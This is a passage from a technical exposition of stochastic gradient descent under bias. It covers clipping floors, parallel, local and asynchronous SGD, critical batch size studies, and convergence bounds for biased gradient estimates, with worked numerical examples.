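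If the variance σ² is finite, this error floor can be bounded. Where the true gradient's norm is at most c/2, clipping removes at most the part of the noise n that exceeds c/2, and that part is never longer than ‖n‖²/(2c). Averaging over the noise shows that the bias is at most σ²/(2c). While the gradient's norm is larger than this, the average clipped estimate has a positive component along the gradient, so small enough steps make progress. Progress is no longer guaranteed once the gradient's norm is of order σ²/c.

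The order σ²/c cannot be improved for a fixed threshold. On the same quadratic, suppose the noise is 2c with probability about σ²/(4c²) and otherwise a small negative constant that makes its mean zero. Clipping removes about half of each rare large value, so the average clipped estimate is zero where the true gradient is σ²/(4c). This floor is 0.025σ when c = 10σ. For thresholds far below σ, it can be close to σ, since the median can lie almost one standard deviation from the mean.

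Whether a particular problem has such a floor depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise in the one-dimensional quadratic is symmetric around zero, the clipped estimates average to zero at the minimum for every threshold, so clipping causes no bias there.

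## Parallel SGD with averaged workers, local steps and stale gradients

Averaging several independent gradient estimates reduces noise, as clipping does, but without the bias that clipping introduces. In synchronous parallel SGD, each of N workers computes an estimate at the same point x_t, and the update uses the average.

### How far more workers help

Let n_1, …, n_N be the noise vectors of the workers. If they are independent, the inner product of any two of them averages to zero, so only the N squares remain:

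E‖(n_1 + … + n_N)/N‖² ≤ σ²/N.

The average is still unbiased, so the earlier guarantees hold with σ²/N in place of σ². The non-convex bound becomes 2Δ/(γT) + γLσ²/N. For Δ = L = σ = 1 and a target gradient norm of 0.1, the best step sizes up to 1/L give these numbers:

| Workers | Step size | Steps | Gradients in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 800 | 80,000 |
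| 200 | 1 | 400 | 80,000 |
| 400 | 1 | 267 | 106,800 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 223 | 223,000 |

The speed-up is linear up to 200 workers. Doubling the number of workers halves the number of steps needed, because less noise allows longer steps. At 200 workers the step size reaches 1/L, beyond which the curvature of the loss makes longer steps unsafe even with exact gradients. Adding more workers then makes the gradient more accurate but cannot bring the guarantee below 200 steps. Other methods face a similar limit, because the chain function used for the lower bounds requires on the order of ΔL/ε² successive steps even with exact gradients.

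Communication also takes time. Dekel, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Distributed Online Prediction Using Mini-Batches*, count time in units of one gradient computation. If a batch contains b examples and adding up the workers' gradients over the network takes δ units, a step takes b/N + δ units, and the speed-up over one machine processing the same examples is

N/(1 + δN/b).

With 100 workers and δ = 10, a batch of 100 gives a speed-up of 9, and a batch of 1,000 gives 50. Larger batches mean fewer updates, but for smooth convex losses this has little effect while the batch size b is small compared with √m, where m is the number of examples processed. The error bound has a batch-size term of order b/m and a noise term of order 1/√m. If b grows with m but more slowly than √m, the speed-up approaches N as the target error goes to zero.

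Dekel and colleagues suggested batches proportional to m^(1/3) and tested the method in a simulated cluster on a log of a billion Bing search queries. With 32 machines, the batch size with the lowest average loss was 512 after 10 million queries but 128 after a billion. The best batch size therefore shrank as the number of queries grew, contrary to the formula, and they conclude that their analysis is too crude to choose a batch size for a particular problem.

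### The critical batch size

The useful batch size depends on how large the noise is compared with the gradient. The descent inequality shows this for a single step. With a batch of B examples and the best step size for that batch, the loss is guaranteed to fall by

(‖∇f(x_t)‖²/(2L)) / (1 + σ²/(B‖∇f(x_t)‖²))

in expectation. The first factor is the progress that an exact gradient would guarantee. If σ = 1 and the gradient norm is 0.1, a batch of 10 achieves 9 percent of this progress, a batch of 100 achieves half, and a batch of 1,000 achieves 91 percent. The turning point is at B = σ²/‖∇f(x_t)‖², a ratio known as the gradient noise scale. It grows as the gradient shrinks, so larger batches should become useful later in training.

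McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a more general form of the noise scale that takes the curvature in different directions into account. For whole training runs they proposed a simple trade-off. To reach a given loss with batch size B, a run needs

E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit) examples and S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B) steps,

where E_min and S_min are the smallest possible numbers. At the critical batch size B_crit, a run needs twice the minimum of both. At a tenth of it, a run uses only 10 percent more examples than necessary but takes 11 times the minimum number of steps. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale predicts the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude on tasks from image recognition to the video game Dota 2.

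The noise scale does much worse for language models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly on the open models OLMo 1B and 7B. They took checkpoints from different stages of training, continued each one with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch whose final loss was within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller one. This batch size was close to zero at the start of training, grew quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. The derivation of the noise scale assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in all directions, and language-model training satisfies neither assumption.

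The growth suggests starting with small batches. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1B model, doubling the batch size twice during the run, and it reached a slightly lower loss than the original model in 43 percent fewer steps. This result is more convincing than the plateau because, at 17 million tokens per batch, each test lasted only about 120 steps. The method assumes that a batch size that has caught up by then will not fall behind later.

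Across separate runs, the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models and found that it grows roughly as the square root of the number of tokens, regardless of model size. At equal loss, a smaller model trained on more data can therefore be trained on more machines in parallel. In one experiment with a fixed amount of data and the best weight decay for each batch size, the loss of a 610-million-parameter model rose from 2.563 with 252 sequences per batch to 2.592 with 1,008 and 2.891 with 8,064.

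Bergsma and colleagues also report an earlier formula by Zhang and colleagues for the critical batch size, defined as the batch size at which a run needs 20 percent more data than the minimum. The formula is 22.91·D^0.47 for D training tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses it as an upper limit, with a safety margin of 20 percent. It gives about 8 million tokens for OLMo's 600-billion-token budget, half of Merrill and colleagues' plateau, and about 1.2 million for a budget of 10.4 billion. But in an experiment of the latter length in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), raising the batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the best achievable loss by no more than 0.004. Definitions and training methods differ between these studies, so such a formula is a better guide to how the critical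 batch size grows than to its exact value.

McCandlish and colleagues' trade-off implies that a batch of one example uses data most efficiently. In practice, very small batches also increase the loss. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, models both effects by writing the final loss as

E + A/P^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ,

where P is the number of parameters, M the batch size in tokens, K the number of steps, and the other letters are fitted constants. The form resembles a convergence bound of order 1/√M + 1/√K for methods that, like Muon, take steps of a fixed size. For such methods a small batch leaves an error that more steps do not remove. Fitted to published training runs with AdamW, the law gives a best batch size of 0.667·D^0.566, or about 300,000 tokens for a budget of 10 billion. It also reproduces the finding that the critical batch size changes with the amount of data but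 hardly with the size of the model.

A moderate error in choosing the batch size wastes little computation. Schaipp estimates that batch sizes wasting at most 5 percent span roughly a factor of four. The law is less reliable for predicting the loss. On one of the two data sets, the fitted value of E, the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters, is about zero, which cannot be right for language.

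### Averaging does not remove a shared bias

If worker i has bias b_i, the averaged estimate is

∇f(x_t) + (b_1 + … + b_N)/N + (n_1 + … + n_N)/N.

The noise term shrinks as N grows, but the mean of the biases need not. Suppose that f(x) = x²/2, γ = 0.1 and σ = 1, and that every worker's estimate is too high by 0.1 because all of them run the same faulty code. SGD then settles around −0.1 instead of 0, at a mean squared distance from the minimum of

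0.01 + 0.053/N.

This is 0.063 for one worker, 0.0105 for a hundred, and never less than 0.01. Five workers reduce the noise to about the level of the bias, and adding more helps little.

Biases that differ between workers can cancel. An important case is heterogeneity, where each worker holds different data and computes the gradient of its own loss f_i, so its estimate is off by ∇f_i(x_t) − ∇f(x_t). If f is the average of the f_i, these errors sum to zero at every point.

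When the method transforms the gradient, it matters whether workers average before or after the transformation. In the earlier Muon example, the true gradient is positive, but an unbiased estimate has the wrong sign four times out of five. If 100 workers average their estimates and then take the sign, the result is correct about 99 times in 100. If each worker takes the sign first, the average of the signs is −0.6 in expectation, however many workers there are. The same problem occurs with larger matrices. *ReasFlow* (2026), which presents an AI system for research in applied mathematics, includes a counterexample in which every worker applies Muon's transformation to its own noisy gradient before communicating. Adding workers then does not speed up convergence, even with perfect communication between all of them. Averaging before transforming restores the usual speed-up.

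Xu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Convergence for Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Biased Gradients*, separated the effects of bias and noise for networks without a central server. Each worker keeps its own copy of the parameters and repeatedly averages it with its neighbors' copies. It also keeps a running average m_i of its own gradient estimates and a second vector v_i, which approximates the average over the whole network:

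v_i ← (weighted average of the neighbors' v_j) + (change in m_i).

The mixing leaves the sum of all the v_i unchanged, and the last term adds to it the change in the sum of the m_i. The v_i therefore always have the same average as the m_i, and the mixing pulls each v_i towards that average.

In the proof, the averaged noise again contributes at most σ²/N. The biases can all point the same way, so if each has squared length ζ², their average can also have squared length ζ². With suitable step sizes and averaging weights, the contributions of the noise and the starting error go to zero, and the bound on the average squared gradient norm approaches 16ζ². The factor 16 comes from the proof technique; in the quadratic example, the squared gradient at the resting point is exactly ζ².

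If the bias is relative, each worker's bias can be as large as a fraction of its own gradient, which is generally not zero at a minimum of the average loss. Heterogeneity therefore remains in the bound and adds a term of order mH² to the floor, where m is the relative bias and H² bounds the mean squared difference between the workers' gradients and their average.

The guarantee of a linear speed-up is of little practical use for sparse networks. Suppose 20 workers form a ring and each gives equal weight to itself and its two neighbors. With the averaging weights that Xu and colleagues recommend, the extra noise term that slow mixing adds to the bound falls below the main noise term only after about 6 trillion steps. In their experiments, on a classification problem with 20 workers in a ring, training stalled at a higher loss when the added bias was larger, which supports the claim that bias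 creates an error floor. The experiments did not vary the number of workers, so they do not test the speed-up.

### Averaging once at the end

Workers communicate least when each runs SGD on its own part of the data and they average only their final parameters. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues analyzed this one-shot averaging in 2010. According to Dekel and colleagues, the bound on expected error in that analysis shows no advantage over running the machines independently. Convexity guarantees that the loss at the averaged parameters is no higher than the average of the workers' losses, but not that averaging N workers gets N times closer to the minimum.

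One-shot averaging works well for quadratic losses because the gradient is linear in x. The average of the workers' gradients therefore equals the gradient at their average position, so that position moves as if the workers had communicated at every step.

Otherwise it can fail even in one dimension. Suppose the slope of f is x to the left of the minimum at 0 and 2x to the right of it, the step size is 1/2, and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A worker to the right of the minimum is pulled back more strongly than one equally far to the left, so workers tend to be further from 0 when they are on the left. If they start at 0, their expected position is −1/8 after two steps and approaches −1/6. Adding workers does not reduce this shift, and after many steps the average of a million independent workers is still close to −1/6. If the workers average at every step instead, most of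 the noise cancels and they all stay close to 0. Using smaller steps also reduces the shift.

For non-convex losses the result can be worse. If f has minima at −1 and 1 with a maximum between them, and half of the workers end up near each minimum, their average is close to the maximum.

### Local SGD

Local SGD is a compromise between synchronous averaging and one-shot averaging. In each of R rounds, every worker starts from the same point and takes K steps of SGD on its own. The workers then average their parameters and start the next round from the average. Synchronous averaging is the case K = 1, and one-shot averaging is the case R = 1.

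Between two averaging steps the workers drift apart, and this creates a bias. Follow the average x̄_t of their positions, even at steps where nobody computes it. It moves by −γ times the average of the workers' gradients, each taken at that worker's own position. By smoothness, the expected value of this average gradient differs from ∇f(x̄_t) by at most L times the root-mean-square distance of the workers from x̄_t. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, assumes that E‖g_t‖² is at most G² and shows that

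(1/N) Σ E‖x̄_t − x_t^i‖² ≤ 4γ_t²G²K²,

where x_t^i is the position of worker i. The reason is that each worker has taken at most K steps, typically no longer than γ_t G, since the last averaging. The bias is therefore at most of order LγGK, and unlike the bias from faulty code, it goes to zero with the step size.

For strongly convex losses and steps proportional to 1/t, the drift adds an error of order K²/T² after T steps per worker, while the averaged noise contributes 1/(NT). Ignoring constants, the drift term is no larger than the noise term if K is at most about √(T/N). With 100 workers and a million steps each, the workers can therefore take about 100 local steps between averages and communicate 10,000 times instead of a million. Stich's theorem gives the same linear speed-up as synchronous averaging with less communication. It requires all workers to sample from the same data, and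 its bound on E‖g_t‖² contradicts strong convexity unless x stays in a bounded region.

The comparison changes if the number of rounds is fixed. Between rounds, synchronous workers can each compute K gradients at the same point and then take one accurate step. This is mini-batch SGD with R steps and NK gradients per step. *Is Local SGD Better than Minibatch SGD?* (Woodworth, Bullins and colleagues, 2020) compares the two methods when all workers have the same data, and *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning* (Woodworth, Patel and Srebro, 2020) compares them when the data differ. The table gives their results for smooth convex losses, up to constants. D is the initial distance from the solution, and H is the root-mean-square size of the workers' own gradients at the solution. Every method also has an error of σD/√(NKR) from the averaged noise.

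| Method and setting | Further worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Mini-batch SGD, any data | LD²/R |
| Local SGD, same data, quadratic loss | at most LD²/(KR) |
| Local SGD, same data | at most LD²/(KR) + (Lσ²D⁴)^(1/3)/(K^(1/3)R^(2/3)) |
| Local SGD, same data | at least (Lσ²D⁴)^(1/3)/(KR)^(2/3) |
| Local SGD, different data | at least the smaller of LD²/R and (LH²D⁴)^(1/3)/R^(2/3) |

When all workers have the same data, drift causes no bias on quadratics, so local SGD benefits from all its KR steps. On other convex losses, it beats mini-batch SGD when communication is rare. Let L = D = σ = 1, ignore constants, and suppose there are enough workers to make the averaged noise negligible. With 100 rounds of 10,000 steps, the error of mini-batch SGD can be 0.01, while local SGD guarantees about 0.002. With 10,000 rounds of 10 steps, mini-batch SGD guarantees 0.0001, but local SGD has an error of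 almost 0.0005 on some losses. In this second case, the workers would do better to compute one gradient per round and stay idle for the other nine steps.

### When the workers have different data

Heterogeneity does not affect mini-batch SGD, because all gradients in a round come from the same point and their differences from ∇f cancel. In local SGD each worker moves towards the minimum of its own loss, and the cancellation is no longer exact. Let two workers have the losses

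f_1(x) = (x − 1)²/2 and f_2(x) = 3(x + 1)²/2.

The average of these losses has its minimum at −0.5. With exact gradients, step size 0.1 and 10 local steps, the second worker almost reaches its own minimum at −1 in every round, while the first covers only about two thirds of the distance to its minimum at 1. Their average settles at −0.20. If the rounds are very long, both workers reach their own minima, and the average is 0. With step size 0.01 and 10 local steps, the average settles at −0.47, much closer to the true minimum.

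The lower bound in the last row of the table shows that local SGD has no worst-case advantage over mini-batch SGD once the heterogeneity H exceeds about LD/√R, however many local steps the workers take. With R = 100 rounds, this threshold is only about LD/10.

The bound applies to a single fixed step size. Workers can instead treat the average change in a round as a gradient estimate and multiply it by a separate outer step size. If the local steps are tiny, all K gradients come from almost the same point, and the method becomes mini-batch SGD. Woodworth and colleagues point out that choosing the two step sizes suitably therefore avoids the dependence on heterogeneity. DiLoCo, a form of local SGD for training language models on poorly connected machines, also separates the local and outer updates, using AdamW for the local steps and a second optimizer with momentum to apply the averaged change.

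Workers that average only with their neighbors have a similar problem, even if they average at every step. *Tight Analysis of Decentralized SGD* (2026) shows that the noise still decreases in proportion to the number of workers, but that heterogeneity and the shape of the network shift the limit point by an amount nearly proportional to the step size γ. Richardson-Romberg extrapolation removes most of this shift by combining two runs. It doubles the result for step size γ and subtracts the result for 2γ, which leaves an error of order γ² when there is no noise. This also works in the local SGD example, where step sizes of 0.01 and 0.02 lead to −0.466 and −0.432, and extrapolation gives 2·(−0.466) + 0.432 = −0.500.

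### Stale gradients

In all these methods fast workers have to wait for slow ones. Asynchronous SGD avoids the waiting. As soon as a worker finishes a gradient, the method applies it, and the worker starts on the next one from the current parameters. Meanwhile the other workers have changed x, so the gradient belongs to an old point:

x_{t+1} = x_t − γg(x_{t−τ}),

where g(x) is a gradient estimate at x and the delay τ is the number of updates since the worker read the parameters. With N equally fast workers, τ is N − 1.

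Staleness is another source of bias. By smoothness, ∇f(x_{t−τ}) differs from ∇f(x_t) by at most L‖x_t − x_{t−τ}‖. Noise alone moves x by about γσ√τ in τ steps, which adds about L²γ²σ²τ to the bound on the squared gradient norm. This is no larger than the ordinary noise term, γLσ², as long as τ is at most about 1/(γL). The gradients themselves also move x, but the resulting bias is proportional to recent gradients and stays small compared with them if γLτ is small.

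In the example with target norm 0.1, γ is 0.005, so the limit is a delay of about 200. This matches the 200 workers at which synchronous averaging stopped giving a linear speed-up. In both cases, the N gradients that the workers compute at about the same time move x as far as one step of size γN, and γN cannot safely exceed 1/L. For convex losses, Alekh Agarwal and John Duchi proved that asynchronous SGD tolerates delays of order √(T/N). Stich notes that his theorem allows a number of local steps of the same order.

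Longer delays can make the method unstable. On f(x) = x²/2 without noise, a constant delay τ allows convergence only if

γ < 2 sin(π/(4τ + 2)).

The step size limit is 2 without delay, 1 for a delay of 1, and about 0.016 for a delay of 99. The delayed correction arrives after x has already passed the minimum, and if the step is too large, each overshoot is bigger than the last.

A bound based on the maximum delay can be far too pessimistic. If one of 100 workers stalls for 10,000 updates, such a bound requires steps of order 1/10,000 for the whole run. But with N workers, the average delay stays below N, because each update makes the N − 1 gradients still in progress one update older and so adds at most N − 1 to the total delay. A simple fix is to discard every gradient whose delay exceeds 2N. Each discarded gradient accounts for more than 2N of the total delay, so the method discards fewer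 than one gradient for every two it applies. The maximum delay is then at most 2N, and the guarantee depends on the number of workers instead of the delay of the slowest one.

Hogwild, which Feng Niu and colleagues introduced in 2011, goes further by letting several processors read and change the same parameters in memory without locking them. A processor may then read a mixture of old and new values. The method relies on gradients being sparse, meaning that each changes only a few parameters, so simultaneous updates rarely overlap. If every gradient changes 10 of a million parameters, chosen at random, two simultaneous updates overlap with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Overlaps are more frequent when some features occur in many examples. The argument doesn't apply to dense neural networks, where nearly every gradient changes nearly every parameter.

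Differences in worker speed can also cause a bias that smaller steps do not remove. Suppose two workers have the losses (x − 1)²/2 and (x + 1)²/2, whose average has its minimum at 0. If the first worker is three times as fast, it supplies three quarters of the gradients, and asynchronous SGD settles around 0.5. Discarding late gradients can make this worse, because they come mostly from the slow workers. The same can happen when all workers have the same data but some examples take longer to process. Gradients from long documents, for instance, would arrive late more often, so the method would discard more of them.

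## What a systematic bias does to the guarantees

Clipping, a fault shared by all workers and uneven worker speeds each made SGD settle at the wrong point, and in each case a separate calculation showed how far off it was. Often, though, all one knows about a bias is how large it can get. Ajalloeian and Stich derive guarantees from such a limit alone. They assume that at every point

‖b_t‖² ≤ m‖∇f(x_t)‖² + ζ².

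The term with m is the relative bias, which vanishes where the gradient does, and the constant ζ² is the absolute bias, which can persist at the minimum. For example, if every estimate is 10 percent too short, m = 0.01 and ζ = 0. If every estimate is too high by 0.1, m = 0 and ζ² = 0.01.

### The descent inequality with bias

Ajalloeian and Stich don't bound the cross term −γ⟨∇f(x_t), b_t⟩ separately but combine it with the other terms of the general descent inequality. If γ ≤ 1/L, the factor Lγ²/2 in front of ‖∇f(x_t) + b_t‖² is at most γ/2. Apart from the noise, the expected change in the loss is then at most

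(γ/2)(‖∇f(x_t) + b_t‖² − 2⟨∇f(x_t), ∇f(x_t) + b_t⟩).

When one multiplies this out, the inner products of gradient and bias cancel, and only ‖b_t‖² − ‖∇f(x_t)‖² remains in the bracket. The result is

E_t[f(x_{t+1})] ≤ f(x_t) − (γ/2)(‖∇f(x_t)‖² − ‖b_t‖²) + Lγ²σ²/2.

Leaving noise aside, the loss falls as long as the bias is shorter than the gradient, whichever way the bias points. Inserting the limit on the bias, summing over T steps and dividing as before gives

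(1/T) Σ E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/((1 − m)γT) + γLσ²/(1 − m) + ζ²/(1 − m).

When m = ζ = 0, this is the earlier bound for unbiased estimates, with the same constants. Ajalloeian and Stich also let the variance grow by up to M‖∇f(x_t) + b_t‖², which only lowers the largest allowed step size to 1/((M + 1)L).

### Slower convergence or an error floor

Suppose first that the bias is purely relative, so ζ = 0. SGD can then still reach any gradient norm ε, and with the best step size it needs at most

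T = 8ΔLσ²/((1 − m)²ε⁴) steps.

For Δ = L = σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this gives 80,000 steps without bias, 320,000 for m = 0.5 and 8 million for m = 0.9. Without noise, the number of steps grows only by the factor 1/(1 − m). Ajalloeian and Stich's theorem gives the same rate but writes it as ε^−2, because its ε bounds the squared gradient norm.

Relative bias slows SGD more when the gradient estimates are noisy. Suppose every estimate is a tenth of the true gradient plus noise, so that m = 0.81. A step size ten times as large would make up for the bias completely if there were no noise, but it also multiplies any noise by ten. The method is then equivalent to SGD with unbiased estimates whose variance is 100 times as large, and it needs 100 times as many steps.

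An absolute bias, by contrast, adds an error floor to the bound. The last term, ζ²/(1 − m), depends on neither T nor γ, so neither longer runs nor smaller steps can lower it. With ζ = 0.1, m = 0 and the other constants equal to 1, 80,000 steps bring the bound on the mean squared gradient norm to 0.02, half of which is the floor. A run 100 times as long, with the best step size for that length, lowers the bound only to 0.011.

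No better floor follows from the same assumptions. To show this, Ajalloeian and Stich take a fixed vector b of length ζ and let the estimate be

g(x) = ∇f(x) + ρ(x)b, with ρ(x)² = 1 + (m/ζ²)‖∇f(x)‖².

The squared bias is then exactly m‖∇f(x)‖² + ζ². Wherever the estimate is zero, the bias cancels the gradient and has the same norm, so ‖∇f(x)‖² = m‖∇f(x)‖² + ζ², and the squared gradient norm is ζ²/(1 − m). For f(x) = x²/2, ζ = 0.1 and m = 0.75, the estimate can be x + √(0.01 + 0.75x²), which is zero at x = −0.2. The bias is 0.1 at the minimum but grows as x moves away, so the estimate reaches zero twice as far from the minimum as it would with a constant bias of 0.1.

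Under the PL condition the same inequality bounds the loss itself:

E[f(x_T)] − f* ≤ (1 − γμ(1 − m))^T Δ + (ζ² + γLσ²)/(2μ(1 − m)).

For f(x) = x²/2 with a constant gradient bias of 0.1 and no noise, the floor in this bound is 0.005, which equals the loss at −0.1, the point where the iterates converge.

The last fraction also shows that a bias with ζ² far below γLσ² makes little difference, because with a constant step size, noise alone keeps the error from falling below a certain level. Ajalloeian and Stich tested this on a badly conditioned least-squares problem with ten parameters, a step size of 0.01 and biases of 0, 0.001 and 0.1. The bias of 0.001 noticeably changed the final error only when there was no noise.

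### How soon bias outweighs noise

Decreasing steps remove the floor caused by noise and leave the one caused by bias. Take f(x) = x²/2 again, with a constant bias of 0.1, σ = 1 and steps of 1/t. The same calculation as for unbiased estimates gives

x_{t+1} = −0.1 − (n_1 + … + n_t)/t,

so the mean squared error after t steps is 0.01 + 1/t. Bias and noise contribute equally after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps the error is 0.0101, of which 0.01 comes from the bias and 0.0001 from the noise. Continuing to a million steps lowers it by less than 1 percent.

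In general, the bias contributes more to the error than the noise does after about σ²/ζ² steps. Before that point, a biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one if it has less noise. An estimate with bias 0.1 and σ = 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.01 + 0.25/t, compared with 1/t for an unbiased estimate with σ = 1. The biased estimate is more accurate for the first 74 steps and less accurate after the 75th.

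### A convex loss on which SGD runs away

A bound on the gradient norm does not always keep x_t near a minimum. Ajalloeian and Stich demonstrate this with the Huber loss, which is a parabola near its minimum and has straight sides:

h(x) = (x² + 1)/2 for |x| ≤ 1, and h(x) = |x| otherwise.

Let the estimate be g(x) = h′(x) − 2, so the bias is −2 everywhere. Since h′(x) lies between −1 and 1, g(x) is never above −1. Every step therefore increases x by at least γ, and x_t goes to infinity from any starting point and for any constant step size. The same happens with decreasing step sizes if their sum is infinite. The theorem holds but is useless here, because its floor for the squared gradient norm is 4 and h′(x)² never exceeds 1.

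This happens because the slope of a convex function need not grow with the distance from the minimum. If the bias were −0.5 instead, SGD would settle at x = 0.5, where the slope cancels the bias. Once the bias is larger in magnitude than the steepest slope, the two cannot cancel at any point. No nonzero bias, however small, is safe for every convex loss. For example, the Huber loss divided by 100 has slopes of at most 0.01 in magnitude, so a bias of −0.02 has the same effect on it.

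Adding a penalty (λ/2)x² to the loss stops the escape, but when λ is small, it does so only far from the minimum. The penalty's slope, λx, balances the remaining −1 at x = 1/λ, which is 100 for λ = 0.01.

The PL condition keeps the loss from growing without bound, because it makes the gradient grow with the loss, but the parameters can still diverge. In a least-squares problem with two identical features, the predictions depend only on the sum of their two parameters. A gradient bias of 0.1 for one parameter and −0.1 for the other moves them apart forever without changing the loss.

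Stronger assumptions about the bias exclude such examples. Ajalloeian and Stich compare their condition with an older one by Devolder and colleagues, in which each estimate must be the slope of a straight line (in higher dimensions, a plane) that never rises above the graph and is at most δ below it at the current point. Suppose δ = 1 and x = 1,000 on the Huber loss. The line's height is at least 999 there and at most 1/2 at zero, so its slope is at least 0.9985. The slope also cannot exceed 1, or the line would cross the graph further out. The permitted error therefore shrinks as x moves away from the minimum, and SGD cannot diverge. Ajalloeian and Stich leave open whether a modified update could prevent divergence under their weaker condition.

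### Why direction matters more than size

A limit on the length of the bias ignores its direction. For example, the noiseless estimates 3∇f(x) and −∇f(x) have biases 2∇f(x) and −2∇f(x), which are equally long and correspond to m = 4. SGD with the first estimate is gradient descent with steps three times as long, which works well if γ is below 2/(3L), whereas SGD with the second moves x_t uphill.

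Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023), in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, therefore put the condition on the angle instead. Their Biased ABC condition consists of two inequalities:

⟨∇f(x), E[g(x)]⟩ ≥ α‖∇f(x)‖² − c,

E‖g(x)‖² ≤ 2A(f(x) − f*) + B‖∇f(x)‖² + C.

The first condition requires the average estimate to have a large enough component along the gradient, up to a tolerance c. (Demidovich and colleagues write b for α.) An unbiased estimate satisfies it with α = 1 and the estimate 3∇f(x) satisfies it with α = 3, both with c = 0. The second is the ABC condition, which Khaled and Richtárik introduced for unbiased estimates. By itself, it would allow the estimate −∇f(x), with B = 1.

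When A = 0, putting both inequalities into the descent inequality and summing gives

(1/T) Σ E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ (Δ/(γT) + c + LCγ/2) / (α − LBγ/2),

provided γ is below 2α/(LB). As the steps become smaller and the run longer, the right-hand side approaches c/α, which takes the place of ζ²/(1 − m) as the error floor. If A is positive, the steps must be of order 1/√(LAT) or smaller, as they must without bias.

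The limit on the length of the bias is a special case of the first inequality. Expanding ‖E[g] − ∇f‖² ≤ m‖∇f‖² + ζ² gives α = (1 − m)/2 and c = ζ²/2, so c/α is again ζ²/(1 − m). A purely relative bias with m < 1 keeps the average estimate within a certain angle of the gradient, which is 45 degrees for m = 0.5. The first inequality with c = 0 allows angles closer to 90 degrees and doesn't limit how long the average estimate can be. Demidovich and colleagues show that each of eight sets of assumptions from earlier work implies Biased ABC, and that Biased ABC implies none of them. Requiring alignment is a much older idea. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, who trace it to work by Polyak and Tsypkin from 1973, already allowed any direction with a sufficient component along the negative gradient and a length in proportion to 1 + ‖∇f(x)‖.

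### A bias longer than the gradient

Rotation gives a clean example of a large but harmless bias. Let f(x) = ‖x‖²/2 in the plane, whose gradient is x, and let the bias be κ times the gradient turned by 90 degrees. The bias is κ times as long as the gradient, so m = κ². Because it is perpendicular to x, one step of gradient descent with this bias changes the squared distance from the minimum to

‖x_{t+1}‖² = ((1 − γ)² + γ²κ²)‖x_t‖².

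The factor is below 1 exactly when

γ < 2/(1 + κ²).

This is also the limit 2α/(LB) from the alignment bound, with α = L = 1 and B = 1 + κ². For κ = 3, the bias is three times as long as the gradient, but x_t still converges to the minimum for any step size below 0.2. The best step size is 0.1. With it, x_t spirals inwards and its squared distance from the minimum shrinks by 10 percent per step, so 88 steps reduce the distance by a factor of 100. A bias that points directly against the gradient prevents convergence if it is even slightly longer than the gradient. For example, if its length is 1.01‖x‖, the estimate is −0.01x, and x_t moves away from the minimum at any step size.

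When the biased estimate is aligned with the gradient, a small step lowers the loss but may move x_t farther from the minimum. Let f(x) = (x_1² + 100x_2²)/2 and x = (1, 0.1), where the gradient is (1, 10). A bias of (−3, 0), about 30 percent as long as the gradient, turns the estimate into (−2, 10). A small step of size γ then lowers the loss by about 98γ but increases the squared distance from the minimum by about 2γ. Ajalloeian and Stich therefore track the loss in their proof. They note that proving the distance shrinks at every step, as is common for strongly convex losses, would require m to be at most μ/L, which is 0.01 here.

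### Examples that arrive unequally often

Alignment can also fail near the minimum even when the estimate looks reasonable. Demidovich and colleagues consider a method that averages the gradients of whichever examples are available, where example i is available with unknown probability p_i. They state that this estimate satisfies the alignment inequality with c = 0 and α equal to the smallest p_i. This is true if all the probabilities are equal, as in the paper's experiments, but not in general.

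Suppose there are two data points, 1 and −1, and the first is always available but the second only half the time. The gradient estimate is x when both are available and x − 1 when only the first is, so its average is x − 0.5. SGD therefore settles around 0.5, although the average loss has its minimum at 0. At x = 0.25 the gradient is 0.25 and the average estimate is −0.25, so their inner product is negative and c cannot be zero. With α = 1/2, the smallest possible c is 1/8. This gives a floor of 1/4 for the squared gradient norm, which is exactly its value at x = 0.5. Unequal worker speeds cause the same kind of bias.

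### Bias that shrinks with the step size

All the floors so far come from a bias that stays the same size. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis treat one that is at most proportional to the step size:

‖b_t‖ ≤ γ_t(q + p‖∇f(x_t)‖), with constants p and q.

The descent inequality with bias shows why this is harmless. The bias contributes the term γ_t‖b_t‖²/2, which is now of order γ_t³ plus a small multiple of the progress. If the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, the total damage is finite, as it is for noise. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis show that, under the Robbins-Monro conditions and without noise, the gradient converges to zero unless f(x_t) goes to minus infinity, which is also the conclusion of their theorem on noisy gradients. Since nothing here is random, this holds for every run.

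They apply it to training that goes through the data in passes without replacement. At a single step of such a pass the bias can be large, as it was for the data points 1 and −1, and a smaller step size does not reduce it, so the bound for an absolute bias would be useless. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis instead treat the whole pass as one step. Suppose there are two examples, and the pass starts at x and moves to y after the first one. The total change is

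−γ(∇f_1(x) + ∇f_2(y)).

Gradient descent on the sum of the two losses would use ∇f_2(x) instead of ∇f_2(y). Since y − x = −γ∇f_1(x), smoothness bounds the difference between these gradients by L‖y − x‖ = γL‖∇f_1(x)‖. If the gradient norm of each example is at most C + D‖∇f(x)‖, the error has the required form. The same argument works for n examples, though the error grows with n because x moves further during a pass.

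The theorem is stated for data in a fixed order, but the error bound is the same for every order, so the proof also covers reshuffling before each pass. The theorem requires a constant step size within each pass and gives no convergence rate.

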